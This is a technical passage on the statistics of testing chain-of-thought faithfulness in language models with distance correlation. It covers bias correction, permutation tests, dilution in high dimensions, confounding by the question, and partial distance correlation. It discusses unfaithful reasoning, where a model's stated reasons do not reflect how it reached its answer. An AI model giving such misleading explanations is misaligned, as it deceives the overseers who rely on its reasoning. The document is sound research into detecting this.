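Leaving the diagonal out of the final average, which Cope suggested might be enough, would lower the floor a great deal but not remove it, because the entries off the diagonal still share the small constant $\mu/n$. In the model case, the floor falls to about $4r/(n^2+4r)$, which for 500 questions and $r = 4{,}096$ is 0.06 instead of 0.97.

Székely and Rizzo's *Rejoinder* to Cope offered a first full correction. The version now in common use comes from Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, who call it U-centring. It sets the diagonal to zero after centring and changes the denominators of the means. For $i \neq j$,

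$$\tilde A_{ij} = a_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} a_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} a_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l} a_{kl}.$$

The same formula turns $b$ into $\tilde B$, and the corrected squared distance covariance is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\sum_{i\neq j}\tilde A_{ij}\tilde B_{ij}.$$

For samples of more than three, the expected value of the unbiased estimator of dCov² equals the population dCov², whether or not the variables are dependent. Replacing the plug-in estimator with it in the numerator and in both distance variances gives the bias-corrected dCor².

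The denominators in U-centring are chosen to cancel any constant $c$ added to every distance off the diagonal. The four terms in the formula change by $c$, $-\frac{n-1}{n-2}c$ twice, and $\frac{n}{n-2}c$, which add up to zero. High-dimensional distances are roughly a large constant plus small differences, and U-centring removes the constant and keeps the differences. Double centring turns the constant into the matrix $-c(I - J/n)$, which pushed the plug-in estimate to 1.

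In Székely and Rizzo's simulation with 30 pairs, the corrected estimate stayed between −0.11 and 0.12 with up to 16,384 columns. Negative values are normal. The entries of a U-centred matrix sum to zero, so the corrected estimate averages exactly zero over all possible shuffles of the activation vectors, and some of the values must be negative. A result of −0.002 therefore doesn't indicate greater independence than a result of 0.002.

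### How far chance moves the corrected estimate

*The Chi-Square Test of Distance Correlation* (Shen, Panda and Vogelstein, 2019) shows that under independence, $n$ times the corrected estimate has a limiting mean of 0 and variance of 2, whatever the dimension. The corrected estimate's standard deviation is therefore about $\sqrt2/n$, or 0.0028 for 500 questions, which is much smaller than the plug-in estimate's error.

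Dimension changes only the shape of the distribution. For single numbers it is lopsided, close to a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom shifted to have mean zero, and for long vectors it approaches a normal distribution. Székely and Rizzo use the high-dimensional case to build a t-test. Writing $R^*$ for the corrected dCor², the statistic is

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{n(n-3)}{2} - 1}\;\cdot\;\frac{R^*}{\sqrt{1-(R^*)^2}}.$$

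When $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the distribution of $T$ approaches Student's t-distribution with $n(n-3)/2 - 1$ degrees of freedom as their numbers of columns grow. Large positive values are evidence of dependence. Even 30 pairs give 404 degrees of freedom, and 500 give 124,249, so the distribution is practically normal. In a published example with 30 pairs of independent 30-dimensional normal vectors, $R^*$ was 0.044 and $T$ was 0.88, for a p-value of 0.19. Over 1,000 repetitions, the test wrongly rejected independence 4.6% of the time at the 5% level. When $Y$ was instead $X$ plus noise with twice the variance, the test rejected independence every time.

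The t-test is slightly too lenient in low dimensions. Shen, Panda and Vogelstein found that for single numbers it rejects about 7% of the time when it should reject 5%. They propose comparing $nR^*$ with the shifted chi-square distribution instead. At the 5% level or stricter, this test doesn't reject too often, whatever the dimension, but it loses some power when dimensions are high. For 500 questions, the 5% threshold for $R^*$ is about 0.0047 with the t-test and 0.0057 with the chi-square test.

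*Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2019) extends the normal approximation to the case where sample size and dimension grow together. With 100 observations, the approximation became more accurate as the dimension rose from 10 to 500. But its conditions roughly require the variance to be spread over many directions, and activations with a few dominant directions may not meet them. A permutation test, which shuffles the data, doesn't need these conditions.

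### The permutation test

A permutation test compares the observed value with values from shuffled data. The analyst keeps the embeddings in order, shuffles the activation vectors among the questions, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this $K$ times. The p-value is

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled values at least as large as the observed one}}{K+1},$$

so 999 shuffles allow a p-value as low as 0.001.

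Cope pointed out that the bias doesn't harm this test, because the shuffled values have it too. A shuffle only reorders the rows and columns of the second distance matrix, so the distances stay the same, the zeros stay on the diagonal, and the denominator of dCor² doesn't change. In the model case with $r = 4{,}096$ and 500 questions, the shuffled values would cluster around 0.97, and an observed 0.97 would be unremarkable. The p-value is valid with either estimate, but only the corrected estimate can also be interpreted on its own. The test takes little computation because the computer calculates the distances only once. With 500 questions, 999 shuffles take about 250 million multiplications.

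The test requires exchangeability: if text and activations are unrelated, every way of pairing the rows of the two tables must be equally likely. This holds when each row comes from a different question and the questions are drawn independently, but not when several rows are samples from the same question.

In an extreme case, an analyst draws 20 chains of thought for each of 25 questions and enters them as 500 rows. The 20 texts for each question are nearly identical, as are their activation vectors, but texts and activations are unrelated across questions. The tables then hold effectively only 25 distinct pairs. The correction removes the bias of a sample of 500, which leaves most of the bias of a sample of 25, so with $r = 50$ in the model case, the "corrected" estimate is about 0.9. Shuffling the rows pairs the 20 copies of each activation vector with texts from different questions, so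 the shuffled values fall close to zero, with a spread of about 0.003. The analyst would get the lowest possible p-value for a dependence that doesn't exist. Real chains of thought for the same question vary more, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

Keeping one chain per question solves the problem. Shuffling whole questions also solves it, because each question's 20 rows move together and the shuffled values have the same inflation as the observed value. Shuffling only within questions instead tests for dependence that remains once the question is fixed.

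Neighbouring tokens cause the same problem because they share most of their context, so both tables drift gradually from row to row. Two unrelated drifts can easily look alike over one chain of thought. Shuffling individual positions destroys the drift, which makes the observed value look exceptional compared with the shuffled values. For time series, Székely and Rizzo draw segments from random starting points and treat each segment as one observation. Their false positive rates were about right unless the segments' total length was large compared with the series. But they checked this mainly on white noise, where neighbouring values are unrelated, and a 500-token chain of thought has room for few separate segments.

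### The same bias in comparisons of neural networks

Small samples also inflate centred kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of dCor² that researchers use to compare the internal representations of neural networks. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes an approximation for two unrelated random matrices, each with $n$ rows and $P$ columns, in which linear CKA is about $P/(P+n+1)$. With $P = 50$ and $n = 500$, that is 0.09, whereas the floor for distance correlation in the model case is 0.29. Advice on sample sizes for linear CKA is therefore too optimistic for distance correlation.

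Murphy and colleagues also tested the bias on brain recordings. They compared layers of two image-recognition networks with people's brain responses to the same pictures, measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and magnetoencephalography (MEG). Biased CKA rose from layer to layer, but it rose in much the same way after they shuffled the brain responses among the pictures, so the rise is not evidence that the networks resemble the brain. For MEG, the shuffled and unshuffled values were equal. Debiased CKA, which uses Székely and Rizzo's U-centring, was zero for the shuffled data and the real MEG data, and slightly positive for the real fMRI data.

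Noise can raise the biased score. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) averages a language model's activations over the tokens it generates, which is one option for the faithfulness test. Adding random noise to these averages, or shuffling how the samples were paired, increased biased CKA but not debiased CKA.

With enough data, the correction removes nearly all of the inflation. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses 25,000 samples of up to 2,048 dimensions, and its debiased CKA on shuffled pairs was at most 0.00054. Biased linear CKA could still reach 0.076 at that size, according to the approximation Murphy and colleagues quote.

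The correction has also changed a prominent conclusion, reported in several studies, that larger models develop increasingly similar representations, even across text and images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argues that two artefacts inflate the scores behind this claim. Wider models score higher by chance, and deeper models give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The paper proposes shuffling the data, repeating the whole search for the best match on each shuffle, and comparing the observed maximum with the shuffled maxima. After this calibration, most of the convergence measured by CKA disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

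Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that the chance level of the maximum grows with effective dimension, so calibrating the maximum can remove a trend that individual layers still have. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign when they used the original study's preprocessing and fixed the layer in advance, at middle depth or at the end. In the faithfulness test, an analyst who searches over layers, token positions and encoders needs to repeat the full search on every shuffle.

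Missing activation columns bias the estimate downward, and correcting for the number of samples doesn't fix this. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased linear CKA is too low when researchers record only some of the neurons. The size of this bias depends on the effective dimension and the number of neurons recorded. By their formula, if the activations had an effective dimension of 200 and an analyst saved a random 200 of 4,096 columns, the estimate would be about 29% below the true value.

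## How the number of dimensions changes the value and what it can detect

The bias correction brings the estimate close to the population value, but the population value depends on how many dimensions the vectors have. A text can describe one part of an activation vector perfectly and still have a distance correlation near zero with the whole vector. When the vectors have many dimensions, a few hundred questions are also too few to detect some kinds of dependence in practice.

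### One coordinate out of thousands

Edelmann and colleagues describe a result from *The affinely invariant distance correlation* (2012) for jointly normal vectors $X$ and $Y$, where the coordinates within each vector are independent with variance 1. If the number of dimensions of $X$ stays fixed while that of $Y$ grows without bound, their population distance correlation tends to zero, however strongly they depend on each other.

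For example, suppose the activations $Y$ are a standard normal vector with $q$ coordinates, and $X$ is the first coordinate, $X = Y_1$, so $Y$ determines $X$ exactly. To find dCor², we take a second, independent pair $(X', Y')$ with the same distribution and measure the distances $|X - X'|$ and $\|Y - Y'\|$.

1. The squared distance $S = \lVert Y - Y'\rVert^2$ has mean $2q$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8q}$. For $q = 4{,}096$ these are 8,192 and 181, so $S$ stays close to its mean. With $\tau = \sqrt{2q}$, we can therefore expand the square root:

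$$\lVert Y-Y'\rVert = \tau + \frac{S-\tau^2}{2\tau} - \frac{(S-\tau^2)^2}{8\tau^3} + \dots$$

2. Since $S = \lVert Y\rVert^2 + \lVert Y'\rVert^2 - 2\,Y\cdot Y'$, double centring removes the constant and every term that involves only one of the two vectors. To first order, the centred distance is $-\,Y\cdot Y'/\tau$.
3. The squared distance covariance is the mean of this term times $|X - X'|$. Only the first coordinate contributes, because the others are independent of $X$. For standard normal variables, the mean of $-XX'\,|X-X'|$ is $1/\sqrt\pi$, so $\mathrm{dCov}^2 \approx 1/\sqrt{2\pi q}$.
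4. The squared distance variance is 0.401 for $X$ and about ½ for $Y$. Dividing by the square root of their product gives

$$\mathrm{dCor}^2 \approx \frac{0.89}{\sqrt q}.$$

At $q = 4{,}096$ the approximation gives 0.014, whose square root is 0.118. The approximation is already good at $q = 10$, where it gives 0.282 and the exact formula for normal vectors gives 0.288.

The other 4,095 coordinates cause the drop. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates are about 90.5 apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. A difference of 2 in the first coordinate adds 4 to the squared distance but only 0.02 to the distance, so the distances barely depend on $X$.

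A text that reports more of the vector does better. If $X$ consists of the first $k$ coordinates of $Y$, dCor² is roughly $\sqrt{k/q}$, apart from a small correction when $k$ is low:

| Coordinates that $X$ reports exactly, out of 4,096 | dCor² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 |
| 4,096 | 1 |

The same formula limits how high the value can go when the two tables have different numbers of columns. With 768 columns for the text and 4,096 for the activations, the value for standard normal vectors can't exceed about 0.43. Edelmann and colleagues conclude that interpreting the value directly is questionable when the dimensions differ. They also point out that the plug-in estimate's upward bias can hide the problem. For a fixed sample size, the dimensions can grow so that the population value tends to 0 while the plug-in estimate tends to 1.

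A small value can be easy to detect. With 500 questions, a corrected estimate of 0.014 is about five standard deviations above zero. The test would almost certainly reject independence, even though an analyst who looked only at the size of the estimate would probably call the estimate negligible.

### Features that vary only a little

Real activation coordinates don't all have the same variance. If $Y$ has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its coordinates are independent and $X$ is the coordinate with variance $\sigma_1^2$, the same expansion gives

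$$\mathrm{dCor}^2 \approx \frac{0.89\,\sigma_1^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}.$$

In the earlier example, ten of the 4,096 coordinates have variance 100 and the rest have variance 1. dCor² is about 0.28 if $X$ is one of the ten and about 0.003 if $X$ is one of the others, although $Y$ determines $X$ completely in both cases. With 500 questions, a value of 0.003 is only one standard deviation above zero, so the test would miss the dependence about three times out of four.

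Transformer language models can have variances far more uneven than this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B were 30 to 40. In the models with very large activations, one or two directions explained 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. In the other models, this took hundreds of directions at every depth.

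When one or two directions dominate, distance correlation mostly measures whether the text varies with them, and the formula above is inaccurate because it assumes that many directions contribute. With hundreds of directions, none dominates and each contributes little. In both cases, a text that tracks one modest feature of the computation gets a low value.

A coordinate's effect on the distances depends on how much it varies between questions, not on its size. If a coordinate is 8,000 for every question, it cancels out of every distance. The choice of token position therefore depends partly on where very large values occur. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations, which are single huge numbers at very few tokens, from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. LLaMA2-7B had 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B had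 25, none in the coordinates with massive activations. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found outliers in a few fixed coordinates, at the start token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. These outliers persisted from the shallow layers through the middle ones and diminished in the final layers.

Pooling can make a constant outlier vary with text length. Suppose the start token always has a value of 8,000 in one coordinate and the analyst averages over all tokens. The outlier then adds 16 to that coordinate's average for a 500-token text and 8 for a 1,000-token text. The pooled vectors would differ mainly because the texts differ in length, and the distance correlation could largely reflect that.

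An outlier that appears for only a few questions can also distort the distance correlation. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) shows that a single outlier among 100,000 data points can push the value towards 1 for independent variables, or towards 0 for perfectly dependent ones. Analysts can limit this by capping extreme values, but this discards any real information in them.

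Changing a model's design may not remove the outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer. The models developed the same kind of start-token outlier inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier larger.

### Why only linear dependence remains

*Distance-Based and RKHS-Based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proved that distance correlation largely loses its ability to detect non-linear dependence in high dimensions.

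The reason is already in step 2 of the calculation above. If both vectors have many dimensions, each centred distance is approximately a dot product: $-X\cdot X'/\tau_X$ for the texts and $-Y\cdot Y'/\tau_Y$ for the activations, where $X$ and $Y$ have mean zero and $\tau^2$ is the mean squared distance in each table. Multiplying the two and taking the mean gives

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau_X\tau_Y}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\mathrm{cov}(X_i,Y_j)^2 .$$

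The right-hand side contains only ordinary covariances between single coordinates. If these are all zero, the main term is also zero, however strong the non-linear dependence is. Zhu and colleagues prove the same for HSIC with a Gaussian kernel and the usual choice of bandwidth, the median distance.

They also show that distance correlation then nearly equals the RV coefficient, an older measure of linear association that is the same quantity as linear CKA. An analyst who chose distance correlation over linear CKA to catch non-linear dependence might therefore gain very little.

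The theorem applies in the limit where both numbers of dimensions grow while the number of questions $n$ stays fixed or grows much more slowly. If $n$ grows and coordinates more than $m$ places apart are independent, $n^2m$ must become negligible compared with the number of dimensions. For 500 questions, $n^2$ is 250,000, far more than the 4,096 columns of a typical activation table. The theorem also requires that the coordinates within each vector are not too strongly dependent. If one or two directions dominate the activations, distances don't settle around their mean, and distance correlation can still detect non-linear dependence on those directions.

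But power starts to fall long before the limit. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulations, $X$ is a standard normal vector and each coordinate of $Y$ is the square of the matching coordinate of $X$, so every covariance between them is zero. With 60 observations and a 5% significance level, the permutation test based on distance covariance detected the dependence 99.4% of the time with 5 dimensions, but only 34.6% of the time with 30. When they used $\log|x|$ instead of the square, power was 80.2% with 5 dimensions and 12.2% with 30. With squares and 30 dimensions, correlation between neighbouring coordinates raised power to 82.4%.

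For the example with squares, carrying the expansion one term further in both tables gives a dCor² of about $1/p$, where $p$ is the number of dimensions. With 500 questions, the test would detect this dependence about half the time at roughly 200 dimensions and almost never at 4,096.

Distance correlation falls even faster as dimensions are added when the dependence is on a combination of coordinates. Let $Y$ be standard normal again and let $X = \mathrm{sign}(Y_1Y_2)$, which is 1 if the first two coordinates have the same sign and −1 if they don't. For instance, $Y_1$ might represent which of two options a hint favours and $Y_2$ which one the model favoured before it saw the hint, while the text reports only whether the two agree.

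Since $X$ is always 1 or −1, $|X-X'| = 1 - XX'$, and the centred distance is exactly $-XX'$. The first-order term for $Y$ contributes nothing because $X$ is uncorrelated with every coordinate. The second-order term in the expansion contains $-(Y\cdot Y')^2/(2\tau^3)$, and multiplying out the square gives a term $-Y_1Y_2Y'_1Y'_2/\tau^3$. Its product with $-XX'$ has mean

$$\frac{\left(\mathrm{E}|Y_1Y_2|\right)^2}{\tau^3} = \frac{(2/\pi)^2}{(2q)^{3/2}}.$$

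The squared distance variances are 1 for $X$ and about ½ for $Y$, so

$$\mathrm{dCor}^2 \approx \frac{2}{\pi^2 q^{3/2}} \approx \frac{0.2}{q^{1.5}}.$$

At $q = 4{,}096$ this is about $8\times10^{-7}$. An analyst would need roughly 4.5 million questions to detect it 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

This example is close to a worst case. A model that writes "the hint agrees with my answer" has to compute that agreement somewhere, and a later layer may well represent it along its own direction. The dependence on that layer would then be linear, although the other directions would still dilute it. The analyst would have to choose the right layer and token position to benefit.

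### When the test keeps its power

In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) trace the common belief that distance-based tests do well in high dimensions partly to simulations that made the problem easier as the dimension grew. If every coordinate of $X$ is linked to a coordinate of $Y$, each added dimension adds evidence of dependence. For a fairer comparison, they propose holding constant the mutual information, which is how much knowing one vector reduces the uncertainty about the other.

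Their simulation of this used normal vectors whose joint covariance matrix had 4 or 8 non-zero off-diagonal entries, regardless of the dimension. The power of distance correlation fell as the dimension rose, and the bias-corrected version did no better. The correction makes the estimate more accurate, but the population value itself moves towards zero as the dimension rises, so the dependence is harder to detect.

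The formula with summed covariances shows how much the two designs can differ. Suppose both vectors have 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1, and linked coordinates have a correlation of 0.5. Then dCor² is about 0.25 if all 4,096 pairs are linked, but about 0.00024 if only four are. With four linked pairs, the analyst would need around 14,000 questions to detect the dependence 80% of the time. So even linear dependence is easy to miss when it involves only a few coordinates.

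The constant-information design seems closer to a chain of thought, since a 500-token explanation doesn't contain four times as much information just because the model's activation vectors are four times as long. However, a text usually reflects many things about the question, including its topic, and these may affect a large share of the activation coordinates. The overall distance correlation could therefore stay high even if the text left out the one feature that decided the answer.

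Gao and colleagues show that if the coordinates within each vector are independent and have bounded moments, the test's power tends to 1 as long as $\sqrt n\,\mathrm{dCor}^2$ grows without limit. They also show that when the dependence is purely non-linear and each coordinate of $Y$ is a symmetric function of the matching coordinate of $X$, such as its square, dCor² shrinks no faster than $1/p$. Power then tends to 1 if $p$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

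In their simulations with squares, the number of dimensions $p$ was about twice $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. Power rose from 28% with 10 observations and 6 dimensions to 96% with 160 observations and 26 dimensions. With correlated coordinates, it rose from 31% to more than 99%.

These results don't contradict Zhu and colleagues' results, because the two papers cover different combinations of sample size and dimension. For 500 questions, $\sqrt n$ is about 22 and $n^2$ is 250,000. An activation table with 4,096 columns falls between the two, where neither theorem applies, and Gao and colleagues describe the overall question as largely open. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the test may work with more than 22 dimensions. The rough figure of 200 for the example with squares suggests that it can.

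### Remedies and their costs

Zhu and colleagues conjecture that, with a fixed sample size, no test can detect every kind of dependence between high-dimensional vectors. Each available remedy improves the test for some kinds of dependence and weakens it for others.

**Rescaling every direction.** The affine-invariant version multiplies each vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which gives all directions the same variance, so a low-variance feature counts as much as any other. In the example with ten high-variance coordinates, this raises the value for a low-variance coordinate from 0.003 to 0.014. It also lowers the value for a high-variance coordinate from 0.28 to 0.014, because all 4,096 directions now contribute equally, including any that contain only noise. Rescaling does not remove the effect of dimension itself, since the vectors in the limit theorem already have equal variances. The method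 also requires more questions than columns.

**Summing over coordinates.** Zhu and colleagues propose adding up the distance covariances of every pair of coordinates, one from each table. In their simulation with squares, which used 60 observations and 30 dimensions, this raised power from 34.6% to 100%. For linear dependence between normally distributed vectors, they expect a moderate loss of power, because the normalised statistic can fall to about 0.79 times its usual value.

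Summing over all pairs of coordinates doesn't require a separate calculation for each pair. Because centring is linear, running the standard calculation once with Manhattan distances, which add up the absolute differences in each coordinate, gives the same result. But Manhattan distances change when the vectors are rotated, so the result depends on the coordinate system, and a meaningful feature of the activations may not line up with any single coordinate.

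The sum also misses joint dependence. In the example with $X = \mathrm{sign}(Y_1Y_2)$, $X$ is independent of each coordinate, so every term is exactly zero in the population. A sum of zero therefore no longer implies independence. Yao, Zhang and Shao (2016), in *Testing mutual independence in high dimension via distance covariance*, acknowledge the same limitation in a related test that adds up distance covariances between pairs of variables. They argue that statisticians usually test for main effects before interactions, and their simulations suggest that little is lost in high dimensions. But Gao and colleagues found that standard distance correlation clearly outperformed the sum over coordinates when $Y$ was the squared sum of all coordinates of $X$, divided by their number.

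*High-Dimensional Independence Testing via Maximum and Average Distance Correlations* (2020) uses the largest distance correlation between any two single coordinates, with a permutation test to account for searching over many pairs. This suits a text that reports one coordinate, because the maximum is then 1 however many other coordinates there are. The paper proves that, with enough data, the test detects dependence if $pq$ grows more slowly than $n^2$ and the number of dependent dimensions doesn't tend to zero, where $p$ and $q$ are the numbers of coordinates on each side and $n$ is the sample size. With 500 questions and 768 and 4,096 coordinates, $n^2$ is 250,000 and $pq$ is about 3.1 million. The maximum also misses dependence that appears only when several coordinates are considered together, and it shows only that something in the text matches something in the activations.

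For the two worked examples with 4,096 activation coordinates, the population values compare as follows:

| Version | $X = Y_1$ | $X = \mathrm{sign}(Y_1Y_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.014 | 0.0000008 |
| Rescaled directions | 0.014 | 0.0000008 |
| Sum over coordinates, normalised | 0.016 | 0 |
| Maximum over coordinates | 1 | 0 |

Multiscale graph correlation uses only the distances between near neighbours. The procedure, described in *Discovering and Deciphering Relationships Across Disparate Data Modalities* (2016), finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each item in one table and the $l$ nearest in the other, then calculates a correlation restricted to those neighbours. It repeats this for every $k$ and $l$ and takes a smoothed maximum of the correlations. The permutation test repeats the whole search for each shuffle.

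Multiscale graph correlation helps with curved relationships, which often look almost straight over short distances. *From Distance Correlation to Multiscale Graph Correlation* (2017) reports that the method had the best power throughout the paper's simulations. It is less promising for the dilution problem because it uses the same distances to choose neighbours. If 4,095 irrelevant coordinates dominate those distances, a question's nearest neighbours are mostly unrelated to the one coordinate that matters. The value is also a maximum over many scales, so analysts can't compare it directly with dCor².

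**Projecting to fewer dimensions.** The analyst could project the activations onto a few directions before running the test. Random directions are quick to compute, and Edelmann and colleagues mention an independence test that uses them. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a squared correlation of about 1/4,096 with any one coordinate, so for $X = Y_1$ the typical dCor² would be about 0.0002.

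Another option is to keep only the directions with the most variance. In the example with ten high-variance coordinates, keeping those ten would leave the value for one of them almost unchanged at 0.29, because they already dominated the distances. A feature in any other coordinate would be lost.

The analyst could also use some of the questions to find the direction that best predicts the text, then run the test on the rest. For $X = Y_1$, weighting each coordinate by its covariance with $X$ over 250 questions typically gives a direction with a correlation of about 0.24 with $X$, which raises dCor² from 0.014 to about 0.046. The two sets of questions must be separate because, with 4,096 coordinates and 250 questions, some direction will fit the text perfectly by chance. The analyst must also choose which feature of the text to predict, and a search for linear directions would still miss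 $\mathrm{sign}(Y_1Y_2)$.

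## Why a high value does not show faithfulness

Suppose an analyst corrects for bias, chooses the dimensions sensibly, and gets a dCor² of 0.6 between 500 chains of thought and 500 activation vectors. The text and the activations are clearly dependent, but the model's stated reasons could still have nothing to do with how it got its answers.

### The question shapes both

Suppose 250 of the questions are about geometry and 250 are about French history, and that within each subject the texts are unrelated to the activations. Suppose also that two texts on different subjects are 20% further apart than two texts on the same subject, and that the same is true of the activation vectors. If the variation within each subject is normal with an effective dimension of 50, the population dCor² is about 0.63. With the typical distance within a subject set to 1, each table has a squared distance variance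 of about 0.016, of which 0.010 comes from the difference between subjects. Both tables share that part, so dCor² is about 0.010/0.016.

A permutation test would correctly give the lowest possible p-value, because the text and the activations are dependent. They are dependent because the question is a common cause of both. If the analyst had used only the geometry questions, the same model would have scored 0.

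The same problem arises when researchers compare neural networks. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random image-recognition networks by adding heavy noise to every parameter of a trained one. On 20 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a centred kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images. Images that resemble each other produce similar activations in almost any network, so the similarities among the images appear in both networks' similarity tables. After Cui and colleagues subtracted the part that the images' own similarities could explain, CKA fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

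The 0.99 may be partly inflated because it came from the biased CKA estimate on only twenty images. But the problem also appeared in a larger comparison. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, adjusted CKA distinguished all 50 pairs of trained networks from random pairs, while ordinary CKA distinguished none or 28% of them, depending on how the random networks were made. In the last four blocks, neither version distinguished more than 4%. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the same effect for similarity measures in general and adds that CKA changes significantly when the inputs come from a different distribution. A dCor² of 0.6 therefore depends partly on the benchmark.

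### Text and activations produce each other

A model samples each token from probabilities that it computes from its activations, so the text depends on the activations whether or not it describes them accurately. Even a text that never mentions a planted hint varies with the activations if it argues for whichever option the hint favoured.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning by how information reaches the answer. In faithful reasoning, it flows from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, while in unfaithful reasoning it can also go directly from the prompt to the answer. The chain of thought may correlate strongly with the answer in both cases.

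In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, in lines such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. One model might compute 96 from the middle step, while another might ignore that step and compute 96 from the original expression. If both always get the arithmetic right, they write identical lines, and only deliberately changing the 18 can distinguish them. Both models need to represent the 18 internally to write it, so text and activations are statistically dependent in both.

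Activations recorded after the text also depend on that text, because the model has by then processed its own words. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under mild conditions, two different input texts almost surely give different activation vectors at the last token. They ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two inputs with the same vector. Their algorithm recovers the exact text from one layer's activations at all token positions. It works through the positions in order, trying candidate tokens at each one until it reproduces the observed vector.

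So the activation vector at the end of a chain of thought determines the text, in principle. An analyst could replace every chain of thought with a random recipe, run the model on the question and recipe, and find that the final activations depend on the recipes. The theorem rules out a population dCor² of zero for any set of texts whose embeddings vary. It doesn't imply a high dCor², because it guarantees only that the vectors differ, not that their distances match the distances between embeddings.

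### Holding the question fixed

If the question is a common cause, the analyst could hold it fixed by asking the model the same question 500 times, sampling a new chain of thought each time. The analyst could then calculate dCor² over the 500 runs.

To see what varies between the runs, write $q$ for the question, $w_1, w_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the chain of thought, and $h_t$ for the activations after token $t$. Let $u_1, u_2, \dots$ be the random numbers that the software draws to sample tokens. Then

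$$h_t = f(q, w_1, \dots, w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = g(h_t, u_{t+1}).$$

The left-hand equation holds because these models process text from left to right. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, the activation vector at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position.

Before the model starts writing, its activations are $h_0 = f(q)$, which is the same in all 500 runs. The activation table then has 500 identical rows, so dCor² is 0 by definition, whether the model is perfectly faithful or invents all its reasons.

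In practice, the same question can produce slightly different activations on different runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the operations in a language model's forward pass are themselves deterministic. But a server usually processes several users' requests together, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how a change in batch size can change the order of additions and hence the rounding. Since dCor² doesn't change with the units of measurement, an analyst could get an ordinary-looking value from rounding differences caused by server load.

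Once the text has begun, the activations do vary between runs, but with $q$ fixed, $h_t$ is a function only of the tokens already written, $w_1, \dots, w_t$. All the variation starts with the random numbers $u$, which have no connection to the model's reasons. If the model gives "First" a probability of 70% and "The" 30%, a random draw decides between them, and the activations then differ between runs because the words differ.

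The words in the stated reasoning are an input to the model's computation, so different words lead to different computations. The text would therefore vary with the computation whether or not it is faithful.

If the analyst only observes the model, using different questions introduces a common cause, while fixing the question produces either no variation or dependence by construction. Useful variation therefore has to come from an intervention.

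Activations computed before the model writes its reasoning are a function of the question, apart from rounding. In every model, they are therefore conditionally independent of the reasoning text given the question. If some dependence remains after a statistical adjustment for the question, it shows only that the adjustment was incomplete.

### Partial distance correlation

Analysts could still keep their 500 different questions and try to subtract the questions' influence using partial distance correlation, which Székely and Rizzo developed for this kind of problem. This method needs a third table, $Z$, which here would hold an embedding of each question.

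1. Calculate the distance matrix of each table and U-centre it, which gives $\tilde A$ for the texts, $\tilde B$ for the activations and $\tilde C$ for the questions.
2. Find the multiple of $\tilde C$ that best fits $\tilde A$ and subtract it. Do the same for $\tilde B$.
3. Multiply the two remainders entry by entry, add up the products, and normalise the sum so that it lies between −1 and 1.

In the population, this is equivalent to

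$$\mathrm{pdCor}(X,Y;Z) = \frac{\mathrm{dCor}^2(X,Y) - \mathrm{dCor}^2(X,Z)\,\mathrm{dCor}^2(Y,Z)}{\sqrt{1-\mathrm{dCor}^4(X,Z)}\,\sqrt{1-\mathrm{dCor}^4(Y,Z)}},$$

where dCor⁴ is the square of dCor². The formula has the same form as ordinary partial correlation. If the text and activations have a dCor² of 0.5, and their values with the question are 0.6 and 0.7, the result is 0.08/0.57, or about 0.14.

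In the example with geometry and French history, pdCor is correctly 0 if $Z$ records the subject. Changing the subject adds a fixed amount to the average distance in each table, so subtracting a multiple of $\tilde C$ removes the whole effect.

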